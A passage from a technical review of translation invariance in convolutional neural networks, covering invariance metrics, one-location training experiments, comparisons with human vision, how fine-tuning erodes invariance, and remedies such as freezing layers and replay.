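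A label can also flip because two classes were almost tied. To rule this out, Azulay and Weiss also measured the average change in the probability that the network assigns to its original first choice. This measure barely changes when a near-tie flips, but it does change when the network's confidence collapses, even if the label stays the same.

### Comparing activations

The other approach skips the label and compares the numbers inside the network. Kauderer-Abrams (2018), in *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced translation-sensitivity maps for this purpose. The test images were handwritten digits from MNIST, the standard collection, centred in a frame of 40 by 40 pixels. Kauderer-Abrams shifted each digit by up to ten pixels in each direction, which gives 21 × 21 = 441 positions. For each position, the map shows

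distance between the outputs for the original and the shifted digit / median distance between outputs for different classes,

where the outputs are the lists of class scores and the distance is the ordinary straight-line one. If a shift moves the output by 3 and the median distance between classes is 12, the entry is 0.25. Zero means perfect invariance, and one means that the shifted digit might as well belong to another class.

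Kauderer-Abrams averaged each map over all shifts of the same length to compare networks in a single plot. This average hides differences between directions, which most of the maps had. For example, a network with a sensitivity of 0 to the left and 0.8 to the right gets the same 0.4 as one with 0.4 on both sides.

Kauderer-Abrams used the maps to compare small networks trained on centred digits with ones trained on the same number of randomly shifted digits. Every network trained on shifted digits was less sensitive to shifts than every network trained on centred ones, even when the former had a single convolutional layer without pooling and the latter had two convolutional and two pooling layers. Depth and filter size made a smaller difference. Kauderer-Abrams concluded that training data matters more than architecture, but tested only a narrow range of architectures. The five networks in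 the main comparison all had a fully connected layer of 100 units, and none of the designs used GAP.

Biscione and Bowers built their invariance metric from cosine similarity, which compares two lists of activations *a* and *b*:

*C*(*a*, *b*) = *a* · *b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and the denominator divides by the lengths of the two lists. The result is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other, and 0 if they have nothing in common. Two averages go into the metric, both usually taken at the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores:

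- *T* is the average similarity between an object at the left edge of the image and the same object at another position.
- *U* is the average similarity between an object at the left edge and a different object at that other position.

The invariance metric is

*I* = (*T* − *U*)/(1 − *U*).

With *T* = 0.9 and *U* = 0.6, the score is (0.9 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.75. This means the shifted copies are three quarters of the way from being as different as two different objects to being identical.

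The correction for *U* is necessary because some networks respond almost identically to every input. Biscione and Bowers found this in some networks with random weights. If such a network has *T* = 0.99 and *U* = 0.99, then *I* = 0/0.01 = 0, even though *T* alone would suggest near-perfect invariance.

The metric is fragile in these cases. If *T* rises from 0.990 to 0.995 while *U* stays at 0.99, *I* jumps from 0 to 0.5, which is a reason to report *T* and *U* alongside it. The metric also depends on the choice of objects. If *T* stays at 0.9, a set of objects that resemble each other more closely might raise *U* from 0.6 to 0.8, and *I* would fall from 0.75 to 0.5 without any change in how the network handles shifts.

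Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, used nearly the same measure as Biscione and Bowers. They calculated (*b* − *d*)/*b*, where *d* is the cosine distance between an image and its shifted copy, and *b* is the cosine distance between two random images, one of them shifted. Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity, so *d* = 1 − *T* and *b* = 1 − *U*, and the formula becomes (*T* − *U*)/(1 − *U*). The remaining difference is that Bouchacourt and colleagues reported the spread over individual pairs, while Biscione and Bowers averaged first.

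Testers can apply activation measures to new objects without first training the network to name them, which can itself damage invariance. But these measures don't reliably predict whether the network's answer will change, because the final layer may ignore a large change in activations or react strongly to a small one.

### Choosing the shift and the background

A circular shift moves pixels that leave one edge of the image to the opposite edge. Because every pixel is kept, any change in the output comes from the network, so circular shifts are the right choice for testing whether an architecture guarantees invariance. However, they poorly approximate the shifts a moving camera produces, and they leave a visible seam where opposite edges of the image meet.

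For a crop shift, Shifman and Weiss resized each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, cut out a 224 by 224 square, and moved the square by a few pixels. This imitates camera movement, so it is the better test for photographs in practice. Results for one kind of shift do not carry over to the other. A network with guaranteed invariance to circular shifts still failed the image search for about one photograph in ten when Shifman and Weiss allowed crop shifts of one pixel. The square can move by at most 32 pixels within the resized photograph, which limits the shifts this method can test.

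To test larger shifts, researchers usually paste a small image onto a black canvas. This keeps all the content, but it changes more than the position. Azulay and Weiss compared this method with cropping, using the same one-pixel shift for both. With crops, the top prediction of VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 changed in 6 to 7 percent of cases. When they shrank the photographs to about 100 pixels and placed them on black, it changed in 18 to 20 percent.

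The small size of the pasted photograph may matter more than the black border. When Azulay and Weiss varied that size, the answer changed about 10 percent of the time for photographs close to the network's expected input size, and about 30 percent of the time for small ones in the more modern networks. Objects that small were rare in the training images. This kind of test therefore measures how a network handles shifts of unfamiliar images, and the network may handle shifts of familiar ones much better.

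One remedy is to avoid the border, as Alabau-Bosque and colleagues did by tiling each photograph into a mosaic, shifting the mosaic, and cutting out a piece of the original size. If the tiles are plain copies, this is a circular shift, with a seam where the photograph's opposite edges meet. Another remedy, used by Biscione and Bowers, is to keep the canvas and object size the same in training and testing, so that only the position is new.

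### Seven networks, five datasets, one location

The first experiment in Biscione and Bowers's 2021 paper is the broadest test of online invariance in standard CNNs. They shrank each picture to 50 by 50 pixels and placed it on a black canvas of 224 by 224 pixels, halfway up the left edge. They trained each network on this one-location dataset until it stopped improving, by which time it classified at least 95 percent of the pictures correctly. Then they tested it on the same pictures placed all over the canvas. They reused the training pictures because a low score on new ones could have meant either a lack of invariance or an inability to generalise to, say, different handwriting.

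There were five datasets with ten classes each, so guessing gives 10 percent:

- MNIST, handwritten digits
- KMNIST, handwritten Japanese characters
- FashionMNIST, small pictures of clothing
- LEEK10, ten images of unfamiliar 3D objects, with only one image per class
- ShapeNet, computer renderings of objects such as taps, benches and buses from many angles

Biscione and Bowers put each network through the procedure twice, once starting from random weights and once from weights already trained on ImageNet. In the second case, training on the one-location dataset could change all the weights (fine-tuning). They ran every combination three times.

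The copies that started from random weights performed as follows away from the trained location:

| Network | Relevant features | Accuracy at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Fully connected final layers, no BatchNorm | At chance on all five datasets |
| VGG16 | Fully connected final layers, no BatchNorm | At chance on all five datasets |
| VGG16bn | VGG16 with BatchNorm | Slightly but consistently better than VGG16 |
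| VGG16bn Anti-Aliased | VGG16bn with a blur before subsampling | Slightly better than VGG16bn, mainly on MNIST and KMNIST |
| VGG16bn F-Conv | VGG16bn with full padding | Slightly better than VGG16bn, mainly on MNIST and KMNIST |
| ResNet-50 | BatchNorm, GAP | Poor |
| DenseNet-121 | BatchNorm, GAP, direct connections from earlier layers to later ones | High on most datasets |

Most of the heatmaps showed high accuracy in a small patch at the left edge and lower accuracy a short distance away. The blur and the full padding, both designed to improve the handling of shifts, helped little when the object moved across the whole canvas. This is unsurprising because VGG16bn still ends in fully connected layers.

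ImageNet pretraining raised accuracy at new locations for every network and every dataset, even for white digits on black, which have little in common with colour photographs. The heatmaps became much more even, though not uniform. The pretrained networks did worst on ShapeNet, whose objects vary the most, and better on the simpler MNIST-like datasets and LEEK10. BatchNorm had helped slightly without pretraining, but the pretrained VGG16 did worse with it (VGG16bn) than without it on every dataset except LEEK10.

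Biscione and Bowers repeated the test for VGG16 with EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters with 26 classes. When VGG16 started from random weights and was trained at one location, it recognised about 5 percent of the letters over the whole canvas, where guessing gives 3.8 percent. Starting from ImageNet-pretrained weights instead, it recognised 84 percent. The architecture, letters and training location were the same, so the difference must come from the starting weights.

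### The two networks that broke the pattern

The paper's abstract describes DenseNet-121 as the one architecturally invariant network in the test because it did well without pretraining. That overstates the result if architectural invariance means invariance guaranteed for any weights. DenseNet-121 subsamples its feature maps and pads them with zeros, as ResNet-50 does. Its accuracy at new locations also rose with pretraining. If the architecture guaranteed invariance, that accuracy would have had almost no room to rise, because accuracy at the trained location was at least 95 percent from the start. The result does show a good degree of online invariance for these objects, more than any of the other six networks achieved.

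The reason is unclear. Biscione and Bowers suggest that DenseNet-121 may benefit from giving each layer access to the outputs of earlier layers and to the input image. Its subsampling may also help. Between its main blocks, the network averages neighbouring values before it discards positions, which acts as a mild blur, and GAP then averages the remaining values. No experiment has separated these explanations.

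ResNet-50 also ends in GAP but ranked near the other end, with the checkerboard heatmap that points to its strides. Averaging over the canvas would have hidden this pattern and made ResNet-50 look as if it recognised objects only near the trained location. The invariance metric agreed with the accuracy results, and after training at one location it was low for every network except DenseNet-121.

### Earlier results with one-location training

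Biscione and Bowers were extending an earlier study from the same laboratory, *The human visual system and CNNs can both support robust online translation* (Blything, Biscione and colleagues, 2020). That study started from five earlier ones that had trained CNNs at restricted positions. Four of the five had moved the objects by less than their own width, and most of these still found large drops in accuracy. In one of them, from 2017, moving 36-pixel-wide digits by 30 pixels reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Yet the fifth study moved Korean letters by up to seven times their own width, and accuracy was still 95 percent, where chance was 50 percent. Blything and colleagues noticed that only the network in the fifth study had previously learned other objects at many positions.

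To test this idea, they trained a VGG16 to sort 24 unfamiliar 3D objects into two arbitrary categories. Each object was 40 pixels wide on a 224-pixel canvas. They varied whether the network was pretrained on ImageNet, whether it had GAP, and whether the training position was fixed or shifted by up to 20 pixels. They ran each of the eight combinations 20 times. At test, they moved the objects by up to 160 pixels, four times the objects' width.

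With GAP, accuracy was perfect at all distances, with or without pretraining. Without GAP, the network that started from random weights failed soon after the object left the trained area, while the pretrained network's accuracy fell only from about 100 to about 85 percent. Varying the training position helped the randomly initialized network near the trained spot but made little difference to the pretrained one.

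The 85 percent here and the 84 percent for EMNIST letters are not directly comparable, because guessing raises the score more when there are fewer categories. If a network guesses whenever it fails to recognise an object, it gets half of those guesses right with two categories, so a score of 85 percent means it recognised 70 percent of the objects. With 26 letters, it gets only about one guess in 26 right, so a score of 84 percent means it recognised about 83 percent.

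Later work found that GAP does not always give a perfect score. In 2026, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues added GAP layers to VGG16 and tested one version on MNIST digits. It lost at most about 4 percentage points at a resolution of 128 by 128 pixels, but the losses formed regular vertical bands, which the team traced to the pooling steps. The bands were invisible on a colour scale shared with the original VGG16, which lost up to 100 points.

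### The comparison with people

Online invariance is interesting partly because people seem to have it. How much they have is hard to measure, and the debate about it can inform how we test networks.

Han, Roig and colleagues (2020) reported the Korean-letter study in *Scale and translation-invariance for novel objects in human vision*. They showed people who could not read Korean a letter for 33 milliseconds, then a second letter about two seconds later, and asked whether the two were the same. The flashes were too short for an eye movement, so the experimenters knew where on the retina each letter fell. They measured shifts in degrees of visual angle (a thumb at arm's length covers about two). When the first letter appeared at the centre of vision, people still recognised letters two degrees tall after a shift of seven degrees. With letters half a degree tall, accuracy dropped significantly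 after a shift of only one degree. Accuracy was lower overall when the first letter appeared away from the centre.

Han and colleagues concluded that human translation invariance is limited. Their CNN did not get worse with distance from the centre, so they rejected it as a model of human vision and proposed one that represents the centre of the image in finer detail. They attributed the CNN's success to its built-in invariance, but they had trained it on digits at many positions and sizes, which could equally explain that success. Their test counted two letters as the same if the correlation between their features exceeded a threshold. This was generous because they chose the threshold separately for each condition to give the highest accuracy.

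Blything, Biscione and Bowers (2020), in *A case for robust translation tolerance in humans and CNNs*, objected to the human half of the comparison. The baseline had both letters at the centre of vision, where eyesight is sharpest, while every shifted condition had at least one letter in peripheral vision. A drop in accuracy could therefore reflect blurrier vision rather than a failure to cope with the shift. The fair comparison is between two letters at the same peripheral spot and two letters on opposite sides at the same distance from the centre. Han and colleagues had included these data in their supplement, and accuracy was similar in the two conditions, even when the letters were 14 degrees apart.

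Han and colleagues had rejected eyesight as an explanation because three Korean readers did well under most of the same conditions. But according to the commentary, Koreans have had years of practice at reading blurry letters at the edge of their vision. This objection seems right because practice can make up for a blurred image, so the Koreans' success does not show that newcomers saw the letters clearly enough.

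In their own experiments, Blything and colleagues taught people the same 24 objects that they used for VGG16. An eye tracker hid the object whenever a person looked away from the centre. Seven experiments with ten people each tested shifts of up to 18 degrees, more than three times the width of the objects. Three of the experiments allow the fair comparison, with each object visible for a tenth of a second at test:

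| Where people learned the objects | Correct at the trained position, 9 degrees from the centre | Correct at the opposite, untrained position |
|---|---|---|
| All at the centre and 9 degrees to the left | 93% | 85% |
| All at the centre, then half on the left and half on the right | 83% | 81% |
| Half on the left and half on the right, never at the centre | 97% | 89% |

Guessing would give 50 percent. People lost between 2 and 8 percentage points, so they have a great deal of online invariance, though it is probably not complete. The team prefers the word "tolerance". The commentary's "near complete" describes a different task, in which people only had to remember a letter for two seconds.

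Of the networks in the study, the pretrained VGG16 without GAP came closest to the human results, with a similar small drop in performance at large distances. This similarity makes sense because the participants had also seen other objects at many positions throughout their lives. The version with GAP did better than people. In the commentary, Blything and colleagues added noise that increased towards the edges of the canvas to imitate blurry peripheral vision. VGG16, pretrained on digits at many positions, then recognised the Korean letters almost anywhere they were still visible. It did not reproduce the asymmetry between learning a letter at the centre and learning it at the edge.

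Similar scores do not imply a similar mechanism. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* cites brain-imaging work in which object representations became more tolerant of such changes from lower to higher visual areas. In 14 CNNs, however, tolerance decreased from lower to higher layers.

When testing a network, the baseline should differ from the test only in position. If a network learns objects at the centre of the canvas and fails at the edge, it may lack invariance, or the padding may have interfered, or the edge may have cut off part of the object. Training a second copy of the network at the edge and testing it there helps to distinguish these explanations.

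### Does random cropping explain the effect of ImageNet?

Biscione and Bowers suspected that ImageNet pretraining works because of random cropping, the usual form of data augmentation. Each time a photograph comes up in training, the software cuts out a rectangle of random size and position and resizes it to fit the network's input, so the same object appears in many positions.

The standard settings make this plausible. The rectangle covers between 8 and 100 percent of the photograph's area, with every value equally likely, so in almost one case in five it covers a quarter or less. A square that covers a quarter of a square photograph is half as wide as the photograph. Depending on where that square falls, the photograph's centre can land anywhere from the left edge to the right edge of the network's input. Even a centred object can therefore appear anywhere across the input, although it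 is also larger than usual and often cut off.

Bouchacourt and colleagues took random cropping apart. They trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet with different kinds of augmentation and measured its accuracy on new photographs:

| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always the central square (no augmentation) | 63.5% |
| Random size, always at the centre | 67.8% |
| Fixed size, random position | 67.9% |
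| Shifted by up to 30 percent, then the central square | 69.1% |
| Random size and position (standard) | 70.1% |

Shifts alone provided most of the benefit to accuracy, which would be odd if the network were already invariant by design. But the result was different when Bouchacourt and colleagues measured invariance itself, using the (*b* − *d*)/*b* formula. ResNet-18 with random weights was equivariant to shifts but not invariant. Training on ImageNet without augmentation made it considerably more invariant, and random cropping added only a little. The team concluded that invariance comes mainly from the variety in the photographs themselves. A vision transformer, which divides the image into patches instead of sliding filters over it, became slightly more invariant than ResNet-18, which also suggests that convolution is not the main source of invariance.

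This counts against random cropping as the main explanation, but it does not refute Biscione and Bowers. Bouchacourt and colleagues shifted photographs like those the network had trained on, so they measured something closer to trained invariance, whereas Biscione and Bowers tested new objects after training at one location. ResNet-18 also has GAP, while VGG16, which gained the most from pretraining, has to learn suitable weights for every position in its fully connected layers. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so without random crops VGG16 might train on too few objects near the edges to learn those weights.

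Neither team ran the simple experiment that would decide the matter, which is to pretrain VGG16 on ImageNet once with random crops and once with central squares only, fine-tune both copies on objects at the left edge, and test them over the whole canvas. Biscione and Bowers did find that networks pretrained on much simpler images, with objects all over the canvas, had an even higher invariance metric on new datasets than networks pretrained on ImageNet. Varied positions can therefore be enough by themselves, though photographs may also contribute in other ways.

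## Pretraining on translated images, and fine-tuning afterwards

A network can learn online invariance from images much simpler than photographs if the objects appear all over the image. Fine-tuning on objects at a single location can then destroy that invariance. Biscione and Bowers found both effects in the second experiment of their 2021 paper.

### Three hundred fine-tuned networks

If random cropping makes ImageNet networks invariant by scattering objects across the image, then any dataset of scattered objects should do the same. Biscione and Bowers tested this in three steps:

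1. Pretrain a network on a fully translated dataset, with each picture at a random place on the canvas.
2. Fine-tune the network on a one-location dataset, with every picture at the left edge.
3. Test it on the pictures from step 2, now spread over the whole canvas.

They used four networks (AlexNet, VGG16, VGG16bn and ResNet-50) and the same five datasets as in their first experiment. They pretrained each network on each dataset, then fine-tuned it on each dataset, including the same one. With three repetitions, this gave 4 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 300 fine-tuned networks. Almost all of them reached at least 95 percent accuracy in both training stages, so a low score in step 3 means that the network failed at new locations, not that it failed to learn the objects.

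Most combinations scored far above the 10 percent expected from guessing. Pretraining on complex images usually carried over to simple ones, but seldom the reverse. Networks pretrained on MNIST digits did well on LEEK10, less well on the Japanese characters of KMNIST, and poorly on FashionMNIST and ShapeNet. Networks pretrained on LEEK10 did poorly on every other dataset. In a separate test, VGG16 learned handwritten letters (EMNIST) placed all over the canvas, then digits placed only at the left edge. It recognised 96.8 percent of the digits over the whole canvas, while a VGG16 without pretraining had done no better than chance.

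Biscione and Bowers ranked the datasets by complexity only loosely. They ordered the three MNIST-like datasets by published benchmark results, and put LEEK10 at the bottom and ShapeNet at the top by their own judgement. LEEK10 has ten images, while ShapeNet has thousands per class, so the ranking partly reflects the amount of data.

Surprisingly, fine-tuning at one location reduced accuracy across the canvas even when the networks had already learned the same objects in pretraining. Networks pretrained on translated ShapeNet recognised at least 95 percent of its objects all over the canvas. After fine-tuning on ShapeNet at the left edge, their accuracy over the whole canvas fell to 79.56 percent. Accuracy also dropped when FashionMNIST was used for both stages.

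### Was the invariance ever there?

A low score in step 3 could mean that pretraining on simple pictures never produced translation invariance for new objects, or that it did and fine-tuning then erased it. Accuracy cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the network can only name the new objects after fine-tuning. Biscione and Bowers therefore used their invariance metric (1 means full invariance, 0 none), which needs no retraining.

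| Stage | Objects measured | Invariance metric |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | All datasets | Below 0.2 in almost all cases |
| After pretraining on a translated dataset | The same dataset | Near 1 |
| After pretraining on a translated dataset | The other datasets | 0.83 ± 0.1 |
| After fine-tuning at one location | The fine-tuning dataset | Lower on average |

The third row is the most important because it shows that, before fine-tuning, the networks already responded to unfamiliar objects in much the same way wherever those objects were. The metric fell only after fine-tuning, so Biscione and Bowers concluded that the networks had learned invariance and then lost it.

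They attribute the loss to catastrophic interference, also known as catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes this as the tendency of neural networks to forget earlier learning rapidly and drastically when they learn something new, and traces its discovery to experiments by McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990). Interference would also explain the lopsided results. A network trained on only ten simple images must change many weights to learn ShapeNet, and some of those weights may be the ones that support invariance. Learning digits requires smaller changes if the network has already been trained on complex objects. The metric is consistent with this account, since networks pretrained on complex datasets mostly kept high scores after fine-tuning, while most of those pretrained on LEEK10 showed a drop.

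The 2020 version of the study suggested the same conclusion, but on weaker evidence. In that version, Biscione and Bowers used only VGG16 and measured plain cosine similarity, which was high after pretraining on any dataset, even one with two images. They had not yet corrected for the similarity between different objects, so the high values could also have meant that the network responded similarly to everything.

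High similarity between a network's activations still doesn't prove that it can recognise objects. Biscione and Bowers (2021) later tested recognition in *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*. They trained seven CNNs on ten ShapeNet classes and tested them on ten others without retraining. Each trial used a target object and five candidates, all randomly shifted. A network was correct if its activations for the target were most similar to those for the candidate showing the same object. The networks scored around 90 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. On photographs of real objects, accuracy across the tested transformations fell by about 16 percent but stayed above that of networks trained without those transformations.

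Networks trained on only five objects per class, 50 in total, did as well as those trained on 500 per class. A small dataset therefore does not prevent a network from learning translation invariance, though it may make the invariance easier to lose. Training on shifted objects did not help the networks with rotated or resized ones.

### Forgetting, or ignoring the empty areas?

Biscione and Bowers also suggest a narrower explanation for the drop on ShapeNet, which is that the network learned during fine-tuning to ignore the parts of the canvas where nothing appeared. A CNN could do this because, as Kayhan and van Gemert showed, the effects of the image border can tie filters to absolute locations. Fine-tuning on objects in only one location does nothing to prevent that.

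The amount of damage from fine-tuning depends on what the network has to learn at the trained location, which favours interference as the explanation. Every one-location dataset leaves the same area empty. If that were enough to make networks learn to ignore the area, fine-tuning on digits should have done as much damage as fine-tuning on ShapeNet, and VGG16 would not have scored 96.8 percent.

The ShapeNet result also fits poorly with the simplest version of that account, because the network had no new task to learn. But ShapeNet objects vary a lot, so a network that is 95 percent accurate still has errors to correct. Fine-tuning corrects them at the left edge but doesn't constrain how the network responds to objects elsewhere.

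The fall in the metric shows that fine-tuning did the damage, but not whether it did so through interference. The metric would fall in the same way if the network ignored everything outside the left edge, because shifted copies of an object would then resemble the original no more than other shifted objects do.

Work on fine-tuning in general suggests a mechanism other than ignoring or, strictly speaking, overwriting. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proved that fine-tuning a network with two linear layers changes its features only in directions that the fine-tuning data cover. The features of other inputs stay as they were, while the final layer adapts to the changed features.

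A small example shows how this could break invariance. Suppose an object activates a weight *b*₁ when it is on the left and a weight *b*₂ when it is on the right, and a final weight *v* multiplies the result. The output is *vb*₁ on the left and *vb*₂ on the right. Pretraining has set all three weights to 1, so the network is invariant. The new task requires an output of 4, and the fine-tuning data show the object only on the left.

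| | *b*₁ | *b*₂ | *v* | Output, left | Output, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning *v* only | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

When all the weights can change, *b*₁ and *v* grow together until their product is 4. The weight *b*₂ never changes, because nothing in the data activates it. The output for the right side therefore falls behind the output for the left, although the network has not learned to ignore the right side. The damage also depends on how much the network has to change. If the required output were 1.21 instead of 4, *b*₁ and *v* would both end at 1.1, and the outputs would be 1.21 on the left and 1.1 on the right.

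One-location datasets fit the theorem's assumptions unusually well. If black counts as zero, a picture at the left edge and a picture that does not overlap it share no non-zero pixels, so they lie in completely separate directions in the theorem's sense. The fully connected layers of VGG16 resemble the example most closely because they have separate weights for each position. But this explanation cannot be complete, because ResNet-50 showed the same lopsided pattern as the other networks even though it averages over positions before its final layer, which forces *b*₁ and *b*₂ to be equal. Its strides, padding or shared filters must play some part.

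Comparing the activations for an object with those for an empty canvas would help distinguish the explanations. If a fine-tuned network does not respond to objects in an area, an object there should produce nearly the same activations as the empty canvas. If the effects of fine-tuning have only failed to carry over to that area, the activations should still differ from object to object.

### When to measure

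An engineer who tests only the finished network cannot tell whether to change the pretraining or the fine-tuning. It is better to save a copy of the network before fine-tuning, and to compute the metric for both copies with the same objects at the same positions. Together with the accuracy of the finished network, the results point to different problems:

| Metric before fine-tuning | Metric after fine-tuning | Accuracy at new locations | Likely problem |
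|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Pretraining did not produce invariance to these objects |
| High | Low | Low | Fine-tuning destroyed it |
| High | High | Low | The final layer reacts to the small differences that remain |
| High | High | High | None at the tested positions |

Accuracy at the trained location belongs next to these figures, since a network that has not learned the objects will fail everywhere.

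Comparison with a third network, trained from scratch on the fine-tuning data, shows whether pretraining helped. This control is needed because pretraining may not increase invariance. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) compared how classifiers that started from ImageNet weights and classifiers trained from scratch handled rotation. The ones trained from scratch were more invariant on one measure of their internal activations.

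Translation invariance needs to be measured again after each further round of training, even if only the augmentation changes. *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, a 2025 study of random augmentation, found that training on two conflicting augmentations in sequence can make a network forget the first. Keeping random shifts in the training data throughout is therefore safer than using them only early on.

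### Remedies with direct evidence

The simplest remedy is to shift the objects in the fine-tuning data too. The network then has trained invariance instead of online invariance, which is enough if it only has to recognise those classes. In the small example, showing the object on both sides would force both outputs to 4.

In *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024) pretrained networks on photographs of objects pasted onto natural backgrounds and altered with three kinds of transformation per run, chosen from 18 that included random shifts. They then fine-tuned the whole networks on new, similarly altered objects. With 2,000 fine-tuning images, networks pretrained on other transformations largely caught up with those pretrained on the transformations used in fine-tuning. With 200 images, spread over 30 classes, they remained clearly behind.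 A few shifted examples per class may therefore not be enough to teach invariance to a network that lacks it. The results combine many transformations, so they don't isolate the effect of shifts.

Shifting the objects is easy when a program can paste them onto a canvas, but harder when somebody has to record new data, as in robotics. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested two robot-control models, OpenVLA and pi0, in scenes where objects were no longer in their usual places. Even after small moves, the robot arm tended to reach for the old location, and success fell to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 units. This failure comes from the same gap in the data, though it is not strictly a failure of invariance, because a robot has to respond to an object's position. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) notes that common robotics benchmarks keep objects in fixed or narrow regions, which lets a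 model succeed by remembering where things are. *RageVLA* (2026) trained a model on scenes with objects and fixtures at random positions, and its performance fell far more slowly than a rival model's as objects moved. The system also gave the model a list of object positions, so the difference cannot be attributed to the new data alone.

Another approach is to recognise new objects by comparison, without retraining. Biscione and Bowers trained a network to judge whether two images show the same object. After training on shifted ShapeNet objects, it was right about 95 percent of the time for shifted objects from new classes and 93 percent for photographs. When the training objects were not shifted, it scored about 51 percent on both, where guessing gives 50. Such a system can store one reference picture of each new object and compare later images with it. Its weights stay fixed, so adding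 objects does not erase what it learned in training.

Architectural guarantees also hold after fine-tuning, because they don't depend on the weights. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) presents a vision transformer designed to respond consistently to shifts, including shifts by half a pixel. After fine-tuning on two collections of small photographs and one of cars, its predictions stayed the same for more than 99 percent of circular shifts. Global average pooling can also help, as it did for Blything and colleagues, but in most networks it doesn't guarantee invariance.

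### Remedies borrowed from other problems

Freezing layers means excluding their weights from fine-tuning. If only the final layer can change, the features below it keep their invariance. This is useful because the invariance partly carries over to new images, as Speicher and colleagues found. They used a sensitivity measure much like Kauderer-Abrams's, on which zero means perfect invariance. Networks trained on a transformation scored 0.15 on new objects, compared with 0.42 for networks trained without transformations. The difference was smaller on random patterns, which look nothing like the training objects, with scores of 0.57 and 0.68.

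None of this shows what happens when the new final layer trains at one location only, because their new layers trained on transformed images. The layer could still latch onto the small differences that remain between positions. The best evidence on freezing itself comes from Kumar and colleagues, who used ten pairs of datasets that differed in other ways, such as photographs and sketches:

| What changes in fine-tuning | Accuracy on familiar kinds of data | Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data |
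|---|---|---|
| All layers | 85% | 59% |
| Final layer only | 83% | 66% |

Training the final layer first and then the whole network did better than either step alone. It beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 1 percentage point on familiar data and 10 on unfamiliar data. In the small example above, this works because no error remains once *v* has reached 4, so further training leaves the other weights unchanged. Stopping ordinary fine-tuning early did not help in the linear model, because the distortion begins immediately.

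During fine-tuning, freezing every layer except the last is the safer way to preserve translation invariance. A common alternative is to freeze only the convolutional layers and retrain all the fully connected ones. In a network like VGG16, this would change the layers that may contribute most to invariance. *Tracking translation invariance in CNNs* (2021) found, in small networks trained on MNIST, that the fully connected layers reduced sensitivity to shifts more than the convolutional layers did.

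Replay, another standard defence against forgetting, mixes old training data into the new. Here the old data would be the translated pretraining images, so every fine-tuning step would also penalise the loss of invariance. Biscione and Bowers proposed using methods against catastrophic interference but did not test any. In their later study, they listed interleaved training, which resembles replay, and methods that restrict which weights can change.

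*An efficient forgetting-aware fine-tuning framework for pretrained universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2025) found that replay and elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task, both reduced forgetting, though in models that predict the forces between atoms. If the old data are no longer available, *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) proposes giving more weight to the new examples that the pretrained model already handles well. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) looks for pretraining methods that leave a model less vulnerable to later changes. These studies measured how well models kept their performance on old data, but a network can keep its accuracy on old objects while losing its translation invariance for new ones.

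Invariance can also be added after training. Eikenberry, Liu and Lee (2025), in *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance*, froze a pretrained network and trained a small network on top of it to make its features insensitive to a chosen transformation, while leaving the features of unaltered images almost unchanged. Using the new features raised classification accuracy from 71 to 94 percent on rotated photographs and from 58 to 86 percent on noisy ones. The method applies to any transformation that a program can generate, so it should be easy to try on shifts, but the main results cover only rotation and noise.

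## Which classes must appear at which locations

In most of the pretraining described so far, every class appeared all over the canvas. Real image collections are rarely so even. For example, a camera above a conveyor belt may record bolts at every position but washers only near the left edge. An engineer would hope that the network learns to ignore position from the images of bolts, and can then recognize washers at any position too.

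In the most direct test, translation invariance learned on some classes did not transfer to another. A VGG16 trained on 25 letters across the whole canvas and one letter in a single quadrant never recognised that letter outside that quadrant.

### Letters confined to parts of the canvas

The test is one of a series at the end of the 2021 paper by Biscione and Bowers. They used only VGG16, which had gained the most from pretraining. They chose the handwritten letters of EMNIST because 26 classes are enough to divide into groups. They kept the canvas and object size from their earlier experiments.

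Biscione and Bowers first tested a simple explanation for the effect of pretraining. A network with no pretraining that learns digits at the left edge may fail elsewhere only because the rest of the canvas was always black. If so, any pretraining that places objects all over the canvas should help, even if no object moves far. They divided the canvas into nine areas and assigned two of the first 18 letters to each. A letter could appear anywhere within its own area but never in another.

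The network recognised each letter only in its own area. With nine equal areas, that means about 11 percent of letters placed at random. Biscione and Bowers also fine-tuned the network on digits at the left edge, and it did not recognise them at other locations. To learn translation invariance, the network therefore has to see the same objects at different locations, not just some object in every part of the canvas.

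The remaining tests divided the canvas into quadrants and treated the upper right one differently:

| Letters in the upper right quadrant | Letters in the other three quadrants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | A to Z | Partial recognition in the empty quadrant |
| T to Z | A to S | No reliable recognition of A to S in the upper right quadrant |
| A to Z | Only A, A to J, A to T, or A to Y | No recognition of the remaining letters outside the upper right quadrant |

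The empty quadrant shows that covering three quarters of the canvas does not guarantee invariance on the last quarter. The result varied a lot between letters. The network recognised E and Z perfectly in the quadrant where no letter had appeared, and several others almost perfectly. Biscione and Bowers could not explain why. After fine-tuning on digits at the left edge, recognition was similarly good across the three trained quadrants and partial in the empty one.

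When the letters T to Z filled the gap in the upper right quadrant, the network could no longer recognise A to S there, even though A to S still covered the same three quadrants as before. Some of this bias survived fine-tuning. The network still misclassified digits in the upper right quadrant, though the boundary was less sharp, and it recognised no digit perfectly across the canvas.

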